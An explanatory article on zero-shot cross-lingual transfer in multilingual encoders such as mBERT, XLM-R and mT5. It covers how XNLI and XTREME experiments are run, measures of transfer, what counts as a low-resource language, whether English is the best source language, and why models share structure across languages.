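# Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer: Fine-Tuning on English, Testing on Low-Resource Languages, and What the Evaluation Assumes

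## How is a zero-shot cross-lingual experiment run?

Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer is a way to get a language model to do a task in a language that has no labelled training examples for that task. A developer takes a model already trained on ordinary text in many languages, trains it further on labelled examples in one language, nearly always English, and then applies it to the others. "Zero-shot" means that the model gets no labelled examples in the new language. The technique is useful because people speak about 6,900 languages, and for most tasks labelled data exists in only a few of them. Researchers also treat the scores in the other languages as evidence of how much ability carries over from English, especially to low-resource languages, which have little text or labelled data for training.

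### One run, from English to Swahili

In a typical run, researchers fine-tune XLM-R, a model from Facebook's AI group, on 392,702 English sentence pairs and test it on 5,010 Swahili pairs.

Pretraining comes first and needs only raw text. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) gathered about 2.5 terabytes of web text in 100 languages and trained XLM-R to fill in gaps. The training program hides some words of a passage, the model predicts them from the rest, and each error leads to a small correction of the model's 550 million parameters, its adjustable numbers. The method comes from *BERT*, in which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained an English model of the same name by hiding 15% of the tokens, which are words or pieces of words. XLM-R's training text doesn't mark any Swahili sentence as the translation of an English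 one. Only a shared set of parameters and a shared vocabulary of 250,000 tokens connect the languages.

Pretraining produces a multilingual encoder, a network that turns each token of a text into a vector (a list of 1,024 numbers in XLM-R) that depends on both the token and the rest of the text. The other common encoder in this literature is multilingual BERT (mBERT), which Google released after BERT and trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages.

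The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of one task. Here the task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labelled "neutral"). If the premise is "The ferry left at six with forty passengers on board", then "There were people on the ferry when it left" is an entailment, "The ferry left empty" is a contradiction, and "Most of the passengers were tourists" is neutral.

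This stage also follows BERT's procedure. The program joins premise and hypothesis into one input, with a separator between them and a special marker at the front. The encoder computes a vector for every token, and the marker's vector represents the whole pair. A small new layer, the classifier, multiplies that vector by a table of weights to get three scores, one per label, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With 1,024 numbers in the vector and three labels, the table holds 3,072 weights. Only these weights are new, but training on the English pairs adjusts the whole encoder as well as the classifier. *XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark that covers nine tasks and 40 languages under one set of rules. Its experiments passed the training data through XLM-R twice in batches of 16, which for this task comes to about 49,000 updates on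 English pairs.

After training, the same network, including its classifier, labels the Swahili test pairs. In the XTREME run, XLM-R labeled 71.2% of them correctly, or about 3,570 of 5,010. It scored 88.7% on the English versions of the same pairs. Random guessing would get about a third right.

The Swahili items belong to XNLI, the most common test in this field, which Conneau, Lample and colleagues introduced in *XNLI* (2018). They took 250 English sentences from each of ten sources, including telephone conversations, government documents and a novel, and had crowd workers write three hypotheses for each sentence, one per label. Four other workers then labelled each pair, and the majority vote decided the final label. Professional translators put the 7,500 pairs into 14 more languages, translating premises and hypotheses separately so that neither would pick up context from the other,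 and the team copied the labels from the English. The pairs are now split into a development set of 2,490, used for choosing settings, and a test set of 5,010. XNLI is therefore a parallel test set, with the same items in every language, provided that the copied labels still fit the translations. Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024), in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, found that the labels often do not fit the Hindi and Urdu translations.

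Some experiments freeze the encoder and train only a classifier, as Artetxe and Schwenk (2018) did in *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond*. Their encoder turns the premise into a vector *p* and the hypothesis into a vector *h*, and the classifier takes as input *p*, *h*, their element-by-element product and the absolute difference |*p* − *h*|. They chose all settings on the English development set and then ran the same classifier on every XNLI language. Because the classifier is trained only on vectors of English sentences, it can classify Swahili correctly only to the extent that the encoder places Swahili sentences near their English equivalents.

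### What "zero-shot" rules out

Definitions of zero-shot cross-lingual transfer share a main idea but differ in details. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) define it by the language of the labels, with the model fine-tuned on annotations in one language and evaluated in another. *Multilingual BERT language model for medical tasks* (2025), one of many later studies that still use mBERT, likewise requires only that the model get no additional training in the target language.

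*Don't Use English Dev* (Keung, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter definition. It rules out using labelled data or parallel text (sentences paired with their translations) from the target language in training, in fine-tuning or in the search for good settings. Parallel text would give the model direct information about which Swahili sentence matches which English one. The ban on using target-language data to choose settings prevents a less obvious use of labels. Fine-tuning produces a series of saved versions of the model, or checkpoints, and a researcher who picks the one that does best on labelled Swahili has used Swahili labels, even if no parameter changed in response to them.

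Zero-shot experiments normally allow a model to train on unlabelled text in the target language. Hu and colleagues set no limit on the amount or kind of this text and ask only that researchers report what they used, especially any signal that links languages. A model tested zero-shot on Swahili may therefore have already trained on Swahili text. XLM-R's pretraining data, for example, contain 275 million tokens of it.

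Published results often break the strict rule. The 2019 XLM-R paper reports 73.9% for Swahili and 89.1% for English, compared with XTREME's 71.2% and 88.7%, but its team chose the model using the development sets of all 15 languages. Conneau and colleagues concede that this is "not fully zero-shot transfer" but argue that real projects often have a little labelled data for validation. XTREME tunes on English alone, but its zero-shot results include an encoder from a translation system trained on parallel text in 103 languages. "Zero-shot" figures from different papers may therefore come from different kinds of experiment.

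In *A Call for More Rigor in Unsupervised Cross-lingual Learning*, Artetxe, Ruder and colleagues (2020) question whether the strict rule corresponds to any real situation. They point out that parallel text is less scarce than researchers usually suggest when they justify doing without it. One corpus of Bible translations covers 837 language varieties, and another collection has around 100,000 sentences per language pair on average across 343 languages. They argue that low-resource languages lack large amounts of any text, not just parallel text. They still think the strict condition is worth studying, because it isolates what raw text alone can provide. They also take a broader view than most of what counts as outside help, since languages that share an alphabet also share names, numerals and web addresses, which a model can use to align them. They are more lenient about tuning, because they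 consider development without any cross-lingual signal unrealistic. They advise tuning on one language pair, testing on others, and reporting exactly what was done. That position seems sensible, since the strict rule is useful for controlled experiments but does not describe the conditions developers actually face.

### Other ways to reach the target language

A zero-shot score means little without something to set beside it, and researchers use four main comparisons.

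Two baselines rely on machine translation. In *translate-train*, the developer machine-translates the English training data into the target language and fine-tunes on the result. In *translate-test*, the training data stays in English and the program translates each test item into English before classifying it. Conneau and colleagues proposed both as baselines for XNLI. They noted that translate-train in its basic form needs a separate classifier for every language, and that translate-test needs a translation system running whenever anyone uses the model. Translation errors can affect the results of both methods, and translation systems tend to be weakest where training text is scarce.

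In 2018, translating the Swahili test items into English worked better than classifying them directly. Translate-test reached 61.8%, while the best direct system, built with the help of 42,000 parallel sentences, reached 55.7%. XLM-R reversed the order a year later, scoring 73.9% on the Swahili items, compared with 66.7% for RoBERTa, a strong English-only model, on their translations. Fine-tuning XLM-R on the English pairs plus their machine translations into the other 14 languages raised its Swahili score further, to 78.0%.

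An *in-language model* is fine-tuned and tested in the same language. It shows roughly how well the encoder could do in that language with enough labelled data. Most low-resource languages lack this data, and XNLI has human-written training pairs only in English, so an "in-language" Swahili model on XNLI is a translate-train model.

*Few-shot transfer* gives the model a small number of labelled target-language examples, usually after fine-tuning on the source language. Hu and colleagues instead fine-tuned mBERT on 1,000 target-language examples and no English. For finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text, mBERT's average F1, which combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its finds that are correct, was 62.2 zero-shot, 77.9 with the 1,000 examples and 88.3 with the full in-language training set. For answering questions from a passage, the 1,000 examples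 gave 58.7, slightly below the 59.7 of zero-shot transfer, and full in-language training gave 74.5. Whether English labels help more than a few hundred hours of local annotation evidently depends on the task.

### Two summary numbers

Researchers usually condense such results in one of two ways. Write E(M<sup>S</sup>, T) for the score of a model fine-tuned on labelled data in language S and tested in language T. The *transfer gap* is what the model loses on leaving its source language:

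$$\text{transfer gap} = E(M^S, S) - E(M^S, T)$$

XTREME reports the cross-lingual transfer gap as the English score minus the average score over the other languages. On XNLI, the gap is 16.5 points for mBERT and 10.2 for XLM-R.

Turc, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer*, prefer a ratio, the *relative zero-shot ability*:

$$Z(S \to T) = \frac{E(M^S, T)}{E(M^T, T)}$$

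The denominator is the in-language model's score, so the ratio is the share of that model's performance recovered by fine-tuning on another language. Turc and colleagues object that the gap doesn't account for how hard the task is in the target language. In their experiments on XNLI, fine-tuning on English and testing on Swahili recovers 81.2% of in-language performance for mBERT and 94.0% for mT5-Base, a later Google model that generates text as well as encoding it.

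The 2019 paper reports the scores needed to calculate both measures for XLM, a predecessor of XLM-R trained on Wikipedia text in 100 languages. Fine-tuned on English, XLM scores 83.7% in English and 58.0% in Swahili. Fine-tuned on a Swahili machine translation of the same data, it scores 66.5% in Swahili. The transfer gap is 83.7 − 58.0 = 25.7 points, and the relative zero-shot ability is 58.0 / 66.5 = 0.87.

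The two measures give different results for Urdu. XLM scores 62.4% on Urdu after English fine-tuning, and the gap of 21.3 points suggests a heavy loss. But it also scores 62.4% after fine-tuning on Urdu translations, so the ratio is exactly 1, which suggests no loss. English data may be as good as Urdu data, or the Urdu reference model may be poor, either because the machine translations are poor or because XLM saw too little Urdu in pretraining. The ratio cannot distinguish between these explanations.

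The ratio is more reliable when the in-language data were originally written in that language, because its denominator is then more trustworthy. In *Analyzing Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer in Supervised NLP Tasks*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned XLM-R on English film reviews to classify them as favourable or unfavourable, and it scored 79.2% on Korean reviews. When fine-tuned on reviews written by Koreans, it scored 90.1%, so the ratio is 0.88. The gap has a different weakness, because it subtracts a score on one test from a score on another, which assumes that a point is worth the same on both.

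### What "low-resource" means

There is no single definition of a low-resource language. Agrawal and colleagues define it by the language's share of the model's pretraining data, which suits transfer experiments because the model learns the target language only from that text. The table gives the amounts of text for XLM-R, from Conneau and colleagues.

| Language | Pretraining text (GiB) | Tokens (millions) |
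|---|---|---|
| English | 300.8 | 55,608 |
| Thai | 71.7 | 1,834 |
| French | 56.8 | 9,780 |
| Norwegian | 49.0 | 8,494 |
| Hindi | 20.2 | 1,715 |
| Urdu | 5.7 | 730 |
| Swahili | 1.6 | 275 |

Agrawal and colleagues count French as high-resource and Hindi, Urdu and Swahili as low-resource. The criterion is how much text in a language people have put on the web and how much of that a particular team collected, which has little to do with the number of speakers. Norwegian has around five million speakers and Hindi several hundred million, yet XLM-R's data contain more than twice as much Norwegian as Hindi.

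Whether a language counts as low-resource can also depend on the model and the unit of measurement. Thai and Hindi each have about 130,000 Wikipedia articles, the kind of text mBERT was trained on. In XLM-R's web data, Thai takes up more disk space than French but has less than a fifth as many tokens, partly because Thai and Hindi letters take three bytes each in UTF-8 and plain Latin letters take one. XLM-R's developers reduced the imbalance between languages in training by sampling each language in proportion to its share of the data raised to the power 0.3. English has about 200 times as many tokens as Swahili but supplied only about five times as many batches.

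Swahili, the standard example of a low-resource language in this work, has far more data than many other languages. XLM-R's training data contain only 56 million tokens of Hausa and 8 million of Oromo, and the great majority of the world's languages do not appear in them at all.

### From a score to a claim

XLM-R labels 71.2% of the Swahili items correctly. Concluding from this that it carries most of its English ability over to Swahili requires the following assumptions.

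- English is a suitable language to fine-tune on, whatever the target language.
- The encoder represents a sentence in much the same way whichever language it is in.
- The checkpoint that does best on English development data is also a good one for the target language.
- The model gets target-language items right through knowledge of the language, without leaning on clues that require none.
- The translated test items keep the meaning of the English originals, and their labels are still correct.
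- A given score stands for the same level of ability in every language.

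## Why is English the usual training language, and is it the best one?

The assumption that English is a suitable source language for any target persists in large part because of benchmarks. Researchers compare a new encoder with earlier ones by running it on a shared set of tasks under the same rules, and the rules of the main multilingual benchmarks since 2020 call for fine-tuning on English.

### How the benchmarks settled on English

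Hu and colleagues gave two reasons for using English as the training language in XTREME. Many tasks have labelled training data only in English, and a single source language means training a model only once per task. They wanted every task to be trainable in under a day on one graphics processor, so that people with little computing power who work on low-resource languages could take part. Seven of the nine tasks involve fine-tuning and two of those share a training set, so six training runs are enough to evaluate an encoder. Using each language in turn as the source would take 15 runs for XNLI alone.

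Using the same source language also makes results comparable between papers. If one team fine-tuned on English and another on Spanish, nobody could tell whether the better score came from the encoder or from the source language. *XTREME-R* (Ruder, Constant and colleagues, 2021) describes its predecessor, XTREME, as an attempt to unify a fragmented evaluation landscape. Three years after XTREME, *Modeling Sequential Sentence Relation to Improve Cross-Lingual Dense Retrieval* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) still gave the same two practical reasons for fine-tuning on English: the supply of data and the need for only one training run.

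Scarce data doesn't explain the choice of English for every task, though. XTREME kept only the English training data for three tasks whose source datasets cover many languages. Its part-of-speech data comes from a collection that covers 90 languages, and its name-tagging data from one that covers 176. Its TyDi QA task, which asks a model to find the answer to a question in a passage, comes from a dataset with questions collected separately in 11 languages. Keeping only English left 3,696 training examples for TyDi QA, although the Arabic training set alone has about 14,000. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT on all the languages together for comparison, it reached an F1 of 77.6 on TyDi QA, against 59.7 after fine-tuning on English.

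They also conceded that English is not generally the best source for every target language, but called it "still the most practically useful setting".

Microsoft's *XGLUE* (Liang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) came out in the same year and also uses only English training sets. It covers 19 languages and has 11 tasks, some of which involve writing text, such as a headline for a news article. The team also tried training on other languages for XNLI. According to Microsoft's announcement of the benchmark, Spanish, Greek and Turkish worked best, beating English by about one point on average. Both teams therefore chose English knowing that other languages could do better.

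XTREME-R revised much of XTREME but kept English as the source language. It covers 50 languages and ten tasks. It dropped two tasks on which models had little left to gain and added three harder ones, including two that require the model to find the right item in a pool that mixes languages. It also added diagnostic tests in 50 languages and asked teams to report the size and training data of their models. Turc and colleagues describe the two new retrieval tasks as having training data in a mixture of languages, but XTREME-R fine-tunes models for both on English alone, using English questions for one and links from English Wikipedia for the other. Zhang and colleagues followed the same procedure.

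Ruder and colleagues acknowledge that zero-shot transfer introduces a bias towards the source language, and that part of the remaining gap between English and other languages is an artefact of the setup. They keep English because training data in other languages is scarce, and they keep the zero-shot condition because they consider it the best way to measure what a pretrained model has already learned about many languages. The second reason supports zero-shot testing in general, so it would apply equally to a German or Arabic source.

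Most of the recent models at the top of the XTREME leaderboard were trained on machine translations of the English data, not only on the English data itself. In XTREME-R's experiments, the largest mT5 model scored 84.8% on XNLI after fine-tuning on English alone and 87.5% after fine-tuning on English plus the translations.

### Fifteen sources instead of one

Turc and colleagues tested the default choice of English. They asked which language a developer should label if they can afford to label only one but want a system that works in many, including some not yet chosen.

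A fair comparison needs the same training examples in every source language, and for most tasks the only way to get them is to translate. For XNLI, Turc and colleagues used the machine translations of the 392,702 English pairs that come with the dataset. They fine-tuned mBERT and mT5-Base separately on each of the 15 languages and tested every resulting model on all 15. They expressed the results as an advantage over English, which is a difference between two relative zero-shot abilities:

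$$\text{advantage}(S \to T) = Z(S \to T) - Z(\text{English} \to T)$$

An advantage of +2 means the source recovers two more percentage points of the in-language model's score than English does. This is a little less than two points of accuracy, because the in-language model scores below 100%. For some of the sources, the table gives the average advantage over all 15 test languages and the advantage on Swahili alone.

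| Source (machine-translated) | All languages, mBERT | All languages, mT5 | Swahili, mBERT | Swahili, mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | +2.0 | +2.2 | −4.5 | +2.7 |
| Spanish | +1.8 | +1.4 | −1.7 | +1.8 |
| Russian | +1.6 | +2.5 | −4.3 | +4.0 |
| French | +1.5 | −0.3 | −1.9 | +0.3 |
| Bulgarian | +0.6 | +3.0 | −3.4 | +4.3 |
| Chinese | −0.1 | +2.8 | −9.0 | +4.8 |
| Thai | −9.4 | +0.5 | −4.8 | +1.4 |
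| Urdu | −11.4 | −0.7 | −16.1 | +1.0 |

Fine-tuning on German beats fine-tuning on English by about two points on average with both models. These averages include each model's score on the language it was fine-tuned on, but that hardly affects the comparison. On the 13 test languages other than English and German, German's advantage over English is about 2.1 points with mBERT and 2.4 with mT5. Russian does nearly as well as German, and its gains extend to languages unlike it, such as Thai.

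How many languages beat English as a source depends heavily on the model. Of the 14 alternatives, six beat English on average with mBERT and twelve do with mT5. The difference is sharpest for Swahili, the standard low-resource test language. With mBERT, the model most studies of the time used, every source except Swahili itself transfers to Swahili worse than English does, including German, while with mT5 every source except Arabic transfers better. Turc and colleagues suggest that mT5 suffers less from a poor choice of source because its pretraining data are more comprehensive.

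PAWS-X, the second classification task, covers seven languages. Models judge whether two sentences with many words in common mean the same thing. Training on English recovers 96.4% of in-language performance with mBERT and 97.7% with mT5. This leaves little room to improve, but training on German gains 1.3 and 1.0 points over English. The larger effects depend on the target language's region. With mBERT, training on Chinese instead of English gains 5.9 points on Japanese and 5.0 on Korean, but loses 2.6 to 5.1 points on each of the four European languages.

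For question answering, Turc and colleagues compared English with only German and Russian, the two languages that had done well on classification. They machine-translated the English training set of SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers are phrases in a Wikipedia paragraph, and tested on XQuAD, which professional translators made from part of SQuAD. A program had to find each translated answer in the translated paragraph. They dropped every question for which it could not find a close match and kept the same 80,000 questions in all three languages.

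With mBERT, fine-tuning on Russian instead of English improved F1 by an average of 2.8 points across the languages not used for fine-tuning, and German improved it by 0.5. The gain on Thai was 8.2 points, from 36.3 to 44.5. With mT5 the result reversed, and English beat German by 3.0 points and Russian by 4.2.

This is the one exception to Turc and colleagues' finding that other languages outperformed English, which held in the other five of six settings (three tasks, each with two models). That count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because English loses a setting if any other language does better. XNLI has 14 other languages, so some would beat English by luck even if all the languages were equally good. Luck is a less likely explanation for German, which beat English on both classification tasks with both models. The mBERT result for Russian on XQuAD is also stronger evidence than the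 rest, because Turc and colleagues had chosen Russian based on other tasks.

### Why mT5 preferred English for answering questions

Turc and colleagues looked for the cause of the exception but didn't settle on one. One possible cause is the way the models produce answers. mBERT marks the start and end of the answer in the passage, while mT5 writes the answer out and sometimes translates it by mistake.

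The test itself may also favour English as a training language. Some XQuAD answers are names that the translators left in English, such as "Lady Gaga". In the Greek test, 9.4% of the answers contain only unaccented Latin characters, the highest share of any language that Turc and colleagues checked. Greek scores also fell the most when they replaced English with German (7.0 points) or Russian (9.5 points). A model trained to copy English phrases has an advantage on such answers, although mBERT did better on the same test when trained on Russian than on English.

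They also tested whether English led only because its training questions were originals and the others were translations. They machine-translated TyDi QA's Finnish training set, 6,800 examples written by Finnish speakers, into English, German and Russian, so that all three were translations. English still led German by 4.8 F1 points and Russian by 10.2. When they translated the Arabic set instead, the leads were 3.7 and 10.7.

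Good translation into English could still be part of the explanation. Turc and colleagues argue against this using the Finnish data, where the English translation transferred 2.1 points better than the Finnish original. But the Arabic original transferred 9.6 points better than its English translation, averaged over six other languages. Arabic is TyDi QA's largest training set, so a developer would have done much better using that set untranslated than translating it into English first.

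Pretraining did affect how English compared with other source languages. The published mT5 was pretrained on a trillion tokens, with more text from languages that had more data. Turc and colleagues pretrained a version on only 32 billion tokens, drawn equally from every language. With that version, German beat English by 0.5 points on XQuAD and Russian beat it by 1.6, and both came within a point of English on TyDi QA. This suggests that English is a strong source for mT5 partly because so much of the pretraining text was English. However, when fine-tuned on English, the balanced version scores only 58.9 on the other XQuAD languages, against 65.1 for the published model, so it isn't worth switching to it just to make German competitive.

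### How much of the advantage comes from translation

All the German, Russian and Spanish training data in the classification experiments was machine-translated from English. This creates two problems for the claim that German is a better source.

Turc and colleagues examined how machine translation can affect which source language looks best. Translation systems are better for some languages than for others, so a language may look like a good source only because its training set contains fewer errors. Machine translation may also help by accident, for example by adding noise that reduces overfitting. To separate these effects from the languages themselves, they used the XNLI test set as training data, since professional translators had produced it in every language. They fine-tuned once on the human translations and once on machine translations of the same 5,010 pairs, and evaluated on the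 development set.

The two versions gave much the same ranking. German's average advantage over English was 1.2 points with human translation and 0.6 with machine translation. For Spanish the figures were 1.5 and 1.4, and for Russian 0.6 and 0.7. Swahili trailed English by 8.9 points even with professional translation, so bad machine translation can't explain why it is a weak source. The experiment fairly clearly rules out machine translation errors or noise as the cause of the ranking. The margins are small, and smaller than in the main experiment, but the training set was also nearly 80 times smaller.

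The other problem remains even with human translations, because they are still translations. In XNLI, only the English training pairs were originally written in their own language, and the test items in the other 14 languages are all translated. Hu and colleagues note that translated text has a less varied vocabulary than text composed naturally. A model fine-tuned on translated German may therefore have been trained on text closer in style to the translated Thai or Turkish test items, which would help it even if German had no advantage of its own as a source language. Comparing human with machine translation can't detect this effect, because both kinds of text are translated. The natural control is to fine-tune on English that has itself been translated, for example into another language and back. Turc and colleagues did something similar only for TyDi QA with mT5, where English was already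 ahead, and not for the classification tasks, on which the claim for German rests.

Still, a resemblance between translated texts can't explain all of their results. If it did, every language with a good translation system should beat English by a similar amount. With mT5 on XNLI, German gains 2.2 points over English and French loses 0.3, although both sets are translations from English into a language with plenty of data. The differences among the translated sources must come from the languages themselves or from how the model treats them. It is uncertain how English would rank among them if its text were also translated, because the style of the training text could explain most of a two-point advantage.

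### Training text that nobody translated

A different design avoids the problem by using text that people wrote in each language. In *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2026) trained models to label sentences in medical abstracts as background, objective, method, result or conclusion. Many medical journals divide their abstracts into headed sections, so a program can label each sentence from its heading and then delete the heading. Yamauchi and Katsurai collected about 32,000 such abstracts in 13 languages and added 20,000 in English. For each of nine languages with enough data, they trained a model and tested it on all nine, which gives 81 combinations of training and test language. They did this with mBERT and with three small generative models.

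English was a dependable source language here. Both it and Japanese did well with all four models, while French and Russian were among the weakest. Transfer also depended on direction. With Qwen2.5, one of the generative models, training on Japanese and testing on Chinese gave an F1 of 0.642 (averaged over the five labels, on a scale from 0 to 1), while training on Chinese and testing on Japanese gave 0.451. Similarity between two languages is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this gap alone.

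The best predictor of transfer that Yamauchi and Katsurai found was the model's score on held-out abstracts in the source language itself. The correlation between this score and transfer was 0.86 for mBERT and between 0.49 and 0.72 for the other models. How closely related the languages were, measured from their grammar, sounds, geography and family, had no consistent relationship with transfer. Similarity in how abstracts are organised had a weak relationship with it. For example, Russian abstracts in the collection have no background section and Chinese ones almost never do, and training on Chinese gave above-average results on Russian. After they allowed for the source's own score, similarity in the proportions of the five labels still helped to predict transfer in three of the four models.

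These results also have confounds. Each language has only one collection, and the collections differ in subject, journals and especially size, from 20,000 abstracts in English to 434 in Indonesian. The study did not equalise the sizes of the training sets, so English may be a reliable source partly because it has the most data. Size doesn't explain everything, since French has the second-largest collection and is a poor source. The generative models also received their instructions in English, which may favour models fine-tuned on English, but mBERT needs no instructions and showed the same pattern.

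Turc and colleagues kept the content of the training data constant, which required translated text, while Yamauchi and Katsurai used original text whose content differed between languages. Neither study measures how good English itself is as a language to learn from. Together they suggest that the quality and quantity of the labelled data matter at least as much as the language. In practice, English usually has the advantage in both, so a developer rarely chooses between English data and equally good German data.

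### Picking a source for a known target

The case for English weakens when the developer knows the target language in advance. In Turc and colleagues' mBERT results, Hindi is on average 2.0 points worse than English as a source language, but it is 7.5 points better when the target is Urdu, which is close to Hindi in grammar and everyday vocabulary though written in another script. Hindi also beats the machine-translated Urdu training set, which gains 5.3 points over English. This is another sign that a model fine-tuned on those translations is a weak reference point.

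Before 2019, experimenters mostly chose a source language by intuition, picking a relative of the target or a language with a lot of data. In *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a program to rank candidate sources for a given target, using features such as family relationship, grammatical properties, shared vocabulary and the amount of data available. The program picked good sources much more reliably than ranking by any single feature did. Hu and colleagues cited this work when they conceded that English is not the best source for every target.

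Later researchers have mostly looked for methods that need fewer resources than a trained ranker. *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reviews several approaches. The simplest uses a database of language features to find the language closest to the target that has labelled data. In 2023 Eronen and colleagues found that sources chosen this way did significantly better than English. Other approaches compare the vectors that a multilingual model produces for each language, which requires access to the model and some unlabelled text.

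*Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Blaschke, Fedzechkina and Ter Hoeve, 2025) measured transfer among 263 languages from 33 families on tagging parts of speech, parsing sentences and classifying texts by topic. Distance between languages predicted transfer, but the most useful measure of distance depended on the task and on how the model took in its text. Within these tasks, choosing a source language by a suitable measure gave adequate results. The dependence on the task fits with Yamauchi and Katsurai's failure to find an effect of relatedness, since recognising the methods section of an abstract depends more on what journals ask for than on the grammar of the language.

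A ranking of source languages is only useful if the recommended language has labelled data. Often it doesn't, and the developer has to translate the English training set, in which case it is usually better to translate straight into the target language. In Turc and colleagues' XNLI results, mBERT scored 18.8 points higher on Swahili when trained on Swahili translations than when trained on English, and 19.5 points higher on Thai when trained on Thai translations. These gains were far larger than those from any other source language. A neighbouring language makes sense when it has its own labelled data, or when translation into the target is as unhelpful as it was for Urdu.

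### What English is a good default for

English is a reasonable choice for a developer who has good labelled data only in English and whose target languages are many or unknown. If a translation system is available, fine-tuning on both the English data and its translations is likely to do better than fine-tuning on English or German alone. If the developer uses a single source language and has no fixed list of targets, as Turc and colleagues assume, translating the data into German first adds a step and may gain a point or two, though for a language like Swahili it could lose more than that, depending on the model.

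English has the merits that the benchmark builders claimed for it as a fixed condition for comparing encoders, but it isn't neutral, because changing the source language can change how far apart two models appear. The relative zero-shot abilities of mBERT and mT5 on Swahili are about 13 points apart after fine-tuning on English. After fine-tuning on Chinese, they are 72.2% and 98.8%, nearly 27 points apart. Reporting results for one additional source language would show how much a benchmark's ranking of models depends on English, and would require one more training run per task.

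English is least suitable as a training language when the goal is to show what a model can't do. mBERT's F1 on the Thai questions in XQuAD was 36.3 after fine-tuning on English questions and 44.5 after fine-tuning on Russian ones, so the lower score isn't the limit of what mBERT knows of Thai.

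## Do multilingual models represent text in a language-neutral way?

Researchers call a representation language-neutral when it encodes meaning the same way regardless of the text's language, and they often treat a good zero-shot score as evidence of neutrality. The term conflates three claims.

- The encoder gives translations of the same sentence nearby vectors.
- A classifier trained on English relies on the part of the vector that languages share.
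- Fine-tuning the encoder on English leaves that shared part intact.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Two translations may have very different representations and still get the same label, if the classifier ignores the differences. Their representations may also be close in the pretrained encoder but move apart as the encoder is fine-tuned on English.

Even the claim that translations have nearby vectors needs explaining, because mBERT and XLM-R are pretrained without information about which sentences are translations of each other.

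### Why models share structure between languages

One explanation for similar representations across languages is that the languages share some tokens, such as names. A model with one vocabulary gives each shared token the same input embedding in every language, which might lead the model to represent the surrounding words similarly too.

Anchors alone give a model limited cross-lingual transfer. Pires and colleagues tested an English-only BERT on name tagging in other languages. Its scores fell as the names in the training and test data shared fewer tokens, and its F1 was near zero for languages in other scripts. The same model did well when trained and tested within one non-English language, so its English vocabulary wasn't the obstacle.

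K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, pretrained BERT models on English paired with Spanish, Hindi or Russian. They then replaced the English with "Fake-English", made by shifting every character's code number by a large constant. Fake-English keeps the grammar, content and word frequencies of English but shares no characters with any other language, so the paired languages had no shared text to act as anchors. The replacement lowered XNLI accuracy by 1.4 points in Spanish (72.3% to 70.9%), 0.5 in Hindi and 0.7 in Russian.

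Changing the word order reduced accuracy much more. When K and colleagues randomly swapped words within the pretraining sentences of both languages, accuracy fell from 70.9% to as low as 62.5% in Spanish and from 59.6% to 43.1% in Hindi. When they instead replaced the target-language text with words drawn at random according to their frequency, accuracy was 34% to 36%, about the same as guessing. A model evidently needs to see which words occur together. The word for "doctor" appears near the word for "hospital" in most languages, and patterns like this don't depend on the script.

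The gap between Fake-English and Russian also depended on depth. It was 21.6 points for a one-layer model and 11.3 points for a 24-layer model with roughly the same total number of parameters.

In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) reached a similar view of anchors, then looked for something transfer does require. They pretrained eight-layer models on English paired with French, Russian or Chinese. Marking every token with its language, so that "Paris" became two unrelated tokens, lowered XNLI accuracy by an average of 1.1 points. Giving each language its own copy of the bottom three layers lowered it by 3.4 points, and doing so for the bottom six lowered it by 22.6. With six separate layers and separate token vectors, accuracy fell to 35.8% for Russian and 34.4% for Chinese, again about chance. Transfer therefore depends on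 the languages sharing enough layers.

Shared layers could help because the languages have similarly shaped representations to begin with. Wu, Conneau and colleagues tested this on BERT models that they had trained separately, each on one language, with no parameters in common. They took the vectors *X* that one model produced for a set of words or sentences and the vectors *Y* that the other produced for the translations, and looked for the best matrix *W* that only rotates or reflects the space:

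$$W^* = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \lVert WX - Y \rVert_F$$

A rotation can't stretch or bend a set of points, so it can align two sets well only if they already have similar shapes. It worked well enough to transfer a name tagger or a parser from the English model to the others, though pretraining on both languages together usually worked better. The researchers hypothesize that a jointly trained model saves capacity by overlapping these similar shapes.

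Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021), in *When is BERT Multilingual?*, disputed the finding that shared tokens hardly matter. They altered English, French, Arabic and Hindi text in controlled ways and pretrained a model on each language together with its altered copy. They compared fine-tuning on the original with fine-tuning on the copy, testing on the copy both times. When only the script differed, fine-tuning on the original scored 1.0 point lower on XNLI, which agrees with K and colleagues. But when word order changed as well, the loss was larger than the two separate losses added together. For English, a new script alone lowered the score by 2 points and reversed sentences alone lowered it by 3, while the two together lowered it by 19. On part-of-speech tagging, the corresponding losses were 0, 1 and 43.

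Both results can be right. English and Hindi share few tokens, so K and colleagues had little overlap to remove, whereas Deshpande and colleagues compared complete overlap with none. Reversing every sentence is also a harsher change than most natural differences between languages. When Deshpande and colleagues gave English a new script and the word order of French, the total loss was only 6 points on XNLI and 2 on part-of-speech tagging. Wu, Conneau and colleagues added anchors by replacing some words in the training text with their dictionary translations, which gained 3.8 points on Chinese but only 0.4 on French. Shared tokens aren't necessary, but they seem to help more as languages differ more in other ways.

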